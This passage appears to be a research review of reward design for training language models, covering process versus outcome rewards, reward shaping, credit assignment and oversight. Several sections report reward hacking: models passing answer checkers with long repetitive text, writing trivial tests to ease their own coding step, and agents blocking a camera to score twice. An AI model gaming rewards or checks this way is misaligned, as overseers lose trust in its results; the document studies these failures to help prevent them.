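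The scores from a process reward model usually lack this guarantee because training uses the scores themselves as rewards, rather than the differences between them. If a promising text scores 0.9, every useless step that keeps it promising earns another 0.9. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that these repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which attempt scores best.

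When rewards are differences in potential, the potential must also be zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) calls this the only requirement for tasks of finite length. If the final potential isn't zero, the total reward depends on how promising the final text looks, so a model could benefit from ending with "Thank you" if the scorer rated that highly.

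Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee still holds if it changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) says the standard guarantee no longer applies directly and recommends a fixed potential. The two views are compatible if each reward subtracts exactly the value that the previous one added, because the intermediate terms still cancel.

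Practical methods often use the theorem's form without keeping its guarantee. *TACO* applies its differences at the level of the group or the whole attempt and then uses GRPO's normalization, so it presents the theorem only as an argument that the method is sound. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats the theorem as an ideal because the true value of an unfinished proof is not available. Even exact shaping only preserves the original objective, so if the final checker accepts bad answers, the best policy under the shaped reward will still exploit the checker.

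### Models hack whole-response rewards too

In one PURE run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the combined rewards but doubled the process rewards. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the final-answer checker and earn the full reward for a correct answer. Training collapsed within five updates. The process reward model didn't detect the repetition because its training data contained no such patterns. Because the run combined both kinds of reward, it doesn't isolate the effect of whole-response rewards, but Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on the positive signals from the checker.

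They then used a repetition detector to remove the reward for repetitive responses. This didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector didn't catch.

Whole-response rewards can also cause milder drift. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the checker looked for a boxed answer but accepted the last number in the response if there was no box. During training, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter checker ended the drift without lowering accuracy.

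### Comparisons in 2026

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two rewards for writing code, one given only if a program passes every test and the other proportional to the number of tests passed. Models started hacking slightly later with the proportional reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and hacking eventually reached about the same level with both. The delay probably arose because partial credit raised the average reward, so early hacks outscored honest attempts by less. Both rewards apply to the whole response, so the comparison covers the effect of partial credit but not of rewarding specific parts of a response.

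In *ACE-SQL* (2026), a model chooses the database columns that another model needs to write a query. A reward for choosing exactly the right set improved the choices by 2.7 points. A graded reward improved them by only 0.8 points and lowered the complete system's accuracy by 1.5 points. The paper suggests that the graded reward encouraged plausible but incomplete selections. It also suggests that the graded reward produced larger and more frequent gradients and so dominated the joint training of the two models.

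Partial credit can also teach things that a sparse reward can't. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5 per cent failed. They report that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach even behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Their dense rewards measured how close the text was to the quotation, or gave credit for known parts of the solution to a single mathematics problem. Developers rarely have such an accurate measure of partial progress.

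Singh and colleagues provide the closest comparison under equal conditions. They divided each response into six segments and scored them with sampled continuations, much as the chain version of Segment Policy Optimization does. They then compared this segment reward with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using four continuations at each boundary:

| What the two methods had in common | Accuracy with segment rewards, relative to GRPO (points) |
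|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

The continuations used 91 per cent of generated tokens, so the segment method made only 50 updates with the same number of tokens that GRPO used for 584. With one continuation per boundary instead of four, the deficit at equal training time shrank to 2.2 points. These losses come from the tokens needed to compute the reward, not from hacking.

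A separate experiment, which compared runs with equal numbers of updates, bears more directly on reward hacking. Singh and colleagues added the segment reward to GRPO's advantage with different weights. Accuracy was within 3 points of ordinary GRPO at weights of 1 or less, but 12.4 points lower at a weight of 5. In one set of saved models from the heavily weighted runs, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent, and the KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the lightly weighted runs.

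The segment reward's update remained closely aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy, and response length hardly changed. Singh and colleagues consider the rising divergence and entropy consistent with over-optimization. This reward was also based on differences in estimated value, as in potential-based shaping, but they centred and rescaled it within each response, which removes that method's guarantee.

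These runs used the same number of updates or tokens, or the same training time, but they could differ in the reward reached and the distance from the starting model. They measured accuracy but not how often the models exploited the reward. It therefore remains uncertain whether segment rewards cause more exploitation than whole-response rewards at the same distance from the starting model.

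## What finer rewards mean for human oversight

To oversee training, people need to see what a reward encourages, object when it is wrong, and correct it. With one score per response, a reviewer can see that an answer scored badly but not which part caused the low score. Scores for sentences or steps supply that detail, but people or software must produce them, and the scores may be wrong.

### What a reviewer gains and loses

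If a judge penalizes the sentence "That was 1968" in the Apollo 11 answer, a reviewer can look up the date and confirm the mistake. If the judge penalizes the true sentence "Armstrong walked first", the reviewer can overrule that label and keep the rest. If the trained model later starts to avoid giving dates, developers can search the training data for penalized sentences that contain them. Finding such sentences only suggests a cause, because labels on other sentences can also affect this behavior through shared weights. Developers would have to retrain without the suspect labels to confirm it.

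*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that step judgements can also catch bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. A judge who reads each step would reject the pens-and-notebook solution, in which two mistakes cancel out. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue that step rewards also have a safety benefit, because they directly encourage reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome rewards encourage whatever gets a good result.

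One argument against finer rewards is that they take more work, since every extra unit needs its own judgement. Judges who look at one step at a time can also miss whether the steps lead to a solution, as when PURE's models wrote sensible plans but never solved the problem. People can't label millions of steps, so developers hand most of the judging to other models. A reviewer may then see exactly which sentence lost points without knowing whether the automated judge is reliable.

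### Credit as a comparison

Anyone can check whether 1968 is the right year. Credit is harder to check because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. As in the Apollo 11 example, Zhang measures it against an alternative. For a unit a, which may be a token, a step or a tool call,

credit(a) = E[ R after a ] − E[ R after a′ ]

Here R is the final reward and a′ is a replacement drawn from a stated set of alternatives. Everything before the unit stays the same, and so do the rules for continuing and scoring the response. The text after the unit may differ, because the model continues from the replacement.

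A step's credit also depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the pens example, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time after the correct multiplication and 10 per cent of the time after a wrong one, so the correct step has a credit of +0.70 compared with the wrong one. Compared with the model's usual mixture of choices, its credit is +0.175. Both figures are right, so nobody can check a credit score without knowing which alternative was used.

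An evaluator can measure a unit's credit by restoring the situation just before it, trying the original and the replacement, and continuing from each under the same rules. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the credit. For an agent, the situation includes files, web pages and anything else that affects the result, even if it isn't in the transcript.

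Old records can replace the experiment only if they include both choices in comparable situations and no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice and the result.

### When the records fit opposite answers

Zhang gives a small example in which no one can tell from the records whether an action helped or did harm. To make it concrete, suppose an agent looks after a server with a warning light that is on half the time. The agent restarts the server when the light is on and leaves it alone when the light is off. Every run succeeds, and the log records the action and the reward but not the light.

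Two accounts of the server fit this log equally well:

| Light | Agent's choice | Actual reward | Reward for the other choice, account 1 | Reward for the other choice, account 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restart | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | Leave alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first account, restarting rescues the server when the light is on and makes no difference when the light is off. The gains from restarting are 1 and 0, so its average credit is +1/2. In the second account, restarting makes no difference when the light is on and would break the server when the light is off. The gains are 0 and −1, so the average credit is −1/2.

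A longer log wouldn't help, because it would only add more of the same two kinds of entry. An auditor who could restore the server to each condition and try the other choice would settle the question in two runs.

### How well replay works in practice

Plain text seems easier to replay than a server, since an evaluator can feed the model the same words again. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this with three models on school-level word problems. For each token where a model had nearly chosen another, the study estimated the token's credit by sampling continuations after the original token and after the runner-up.

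Matteson made the estimates three times with the same random seeds. The first two passes resumed from the model's saved internal state, and the third processed the text afresh. In the main experiment, the first two passes were set up identically, but they differed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 15.1 per cent of the cases that counted. Processing the text afresh changed the result in 33.8 per cent of them.

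The cause is rounding. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order depending on how requests are grouped, and the small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. When Matteson used software that keeps the order constant, all three passes matched exactly.

Most of the disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative value, and they seemed to cancel on average, so training that averages over many tokens is fairly safe. The disagreements matter more to an auditor who wants to know about one particular token, or to a developer who trains only on tokens whose credit passes a threshold. Of the tokens that either the first or the third pass would have selected in the main experiment, both would have selected only 68 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for two identical passes.

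Many methods have no such experiment behind their scores. Zhang treats the outputs of critics, process reward models and judge models as proxies until someone compares them with real continuations or interventions. In an audit of 42 papers on credit assignment, 32 addressed settings where intermediate correctness is hard to verify. That count is approximate because the two people who classified the papers agreed less on this label than on any other (Cohen's kappa was 0.543, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers also weren't a random sample of the field.

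### The first comparisons of steps and outcomes

Researchers first compared the two kinds of judgement in mathematics, where checking the final answer is easy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a mistake in its reasoning. One such solution correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks every two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

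| Training | Wrong final answers (%) | Faulty reasoning behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome-trained reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then an outcome-trained reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then a step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

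The first two rows have similar answer errors but quite different reasoning errors, so measuring only final answers would miss the difference. But the first row uses complete human solutions as examples, not step rewards. The last two rows are a closer comparison of reward models, and they show no clear benefit from step labels. The reasoning figures are also noisy. The 3.4 per cent could be anything from 0 to 6.8, depending on whether one or both raters had to find a mistake.

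The result in the fourth row is good partly because the outcome-trained reward model had learned to recognize sound steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces a right answer. In other domains, a model can score well by behaving badly, for instance when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

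Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, covering about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Their step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for an outcome-trained model. The two reward models had different training sets, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, with labels from the large reward model instead of people.

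These results are about choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use either reward to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiments don't show what a policy does when it is trained to score well with a step judge. Later work with PURE and other process rewards showed that a policy can learn to exploit such a judge. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) also leaves open whether training on mathematical steps helps with medicine, law or biology, where errors are less clear-cut.

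### Step judges on harder work

By 2025, models could write long proofs with no final answer to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, had mathematicians label all 1,860 steps, and tested 29 automated verifiers. Their score is low if a verifier does badly on either correct or incorrect material, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model that had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench scored only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 85.8 at judging individual steps.

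A proof can be wrong even when most of its steps are correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A small error, however, may not invalidate a proof. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, therefore asked experts to read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. A rule that stops at the first error could penalize a slip in notation and miss a fatal error later in the proof.

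Kong and colleagues also checked whether automated verifiers gave sound reasons for their verdicts. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 per cent when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. Roughly a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with an inadequate reason. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who relies on such an explanation would be arguing about the wrong passage. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping proofs on which repeated automated checks disagreed, and they tested models from mid-2026.

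### What labels cost

Judging each of the m steps in a solution takes annotators m times as much work as judging only the result. For 100 questions with 10 solutions each and 20 steps per solution, that means 20,000 judgements instead of 1,000. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) reports a fourfold difference in a simple arithmetic game. Outcome labels take even less work when a program can compare answers with a known solution.

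Harder material also takes longer to label per step. Labeling *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or over 16 minutes per step. Lightman and colleagues saved effort by ending the labeling of each solution at its first wrong step and by showing annotators mostly solutions that were wrong but that the reward model had rated highly. In a simulated test, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

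Annotators can also correct a step, which gives a model more information than a mark does. In *ToolComp* (2025), a set of tasks that require several tools, annotators had to rewrite each wrong step before the model could continue. Uesato and colleagues tried asking for corrections but stopped because annotators drifted towards the reference solution, even when the model had taken a different valid route, and because the researchers had no easy way to measure agreement.

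### How far annotators agree

Uesato and colleagues admitted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators after a qualifying test, and later discarded the work of four of them. The remaining annotators agreed very well on the first wrong step, with a kappa of 0.915. That figure slightly overstates agreement, because the researchers had used the same problems to exclude unreliable annotators.

Agreement was much worse on whether a solution with the right final answer also had sound reasoning. Annotators gave the same verdict 87 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 because most of these solutions had sound reasoning, so two annotators would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance. This weakens the case for step judgements, because they add most when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, which is where annotators found them hardest to make consistently.

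People also disagree when they judge whole responses. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58 per cent of the time and were within one point 85 per cent of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades.

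On easier material, automated labels can look almost as good as human ones. In the *OVM* study, three people agreed with one another on 88 to 91 per cent of 116 samples, and with GPT-4 on 86 or 87 per cent. Results like these make it tempting to automate the rest, and then people judge less and less of what trains the model. Kong and colleagues trained their own proof verifier with GRPO, using another model to compare its reports with about 2,000 expert annotations. They added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had accepted. Experts set the original standard, but new proofs are scored by a model that was trained using another model's judgments.

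### Rewarding approval instead of results

Some researchers want step rewards to depend on an overseer's judgement alone. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a model to choose each action for its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier ones. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds promising.

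In the main experiment testing MONA with a language model, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the held-out tests.

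Both versions received the same rewards at the same two steps, so finer rewards alone didn't prevent the cheating. One version avoided it because the reward for passing the tests didn't reinforce the way the model had written them.

MONA doesn't help if the model can cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that returns the answers its tests expect. It can also rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. And it works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, reward hacking returned.

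This conflicts with the idea of checking credit by experiment. Sampled continuations can measure a step's credit, but using that measurement as the reward ties the reward to the outcome, which MONA has to avoid. A developer can still use sampled continuations to check an overseer's judgement after training. If they are used as the training reward, the model again gains from any route to a high score, including routes the overseer would reject.

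A good overseer may also be hard to build. In a toy version of the problem, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) starts from the original results, in which agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and agents trained using MONA with perfect approval behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. It then replaces perfect approval with a learned model. The best run never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned the task yet.

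### Checks an auditor could require

An auditor can't reread every judgement, but can ask for tests that would expose the likeliest failures:

| Check | How to do it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per token | Compare the trained and reference models' predictions at every position | Changes in passages that the reward was not meant to affect |
| Unrelated prompts | Repeat tests of other abilities and of similar but harmless requests | Lost skills and unwanted refusals |
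| Second evaluator | Score the results with a judge that played no part in training | Gains that exist only in the first judge's opinion |
| Repeated credit estimates | Run the same estimate again, then vary the replacement | Scores that depend on noise or on a convenient comparison |
| Shuffled credit | Train again with the same scores assigned to the wrong tokens | Gains that don't depend on finding the right tokens |

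Drift needs to be measured alongside behaviour, because SAVeR² kept average drift on general prompts low and still made a model refuse far more harmless requests. The second evaluator should also be substantively different from the first. In Mask-DPO, the benefit from masking was much larger when scored by the annotator that had labelled the training data than when scored by an independent evaluator. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if their verifier approves it in all eight attempts, which helps catch errors that the verifier misses by chance but not errors that it misses every time.

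Se-DPO's token credits changed substantially during training, so an auditor who saw only the final credits would not know what had driven the earlier updates. Developers would need to save the credits throughout training.

Zhang proposes a standard card for such claims. Researchers would state which unit receives credit, what they compared it with, how they restored the earlier state, how they continued and scored each branch, how uncertain the result is and how the credit enters the update. Current reporting falls well short of that. Among the 42 papers in the audit, only 1 of 15 on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents reported results from repeated training runs. No independent authors or reviewers have tested the card yet.
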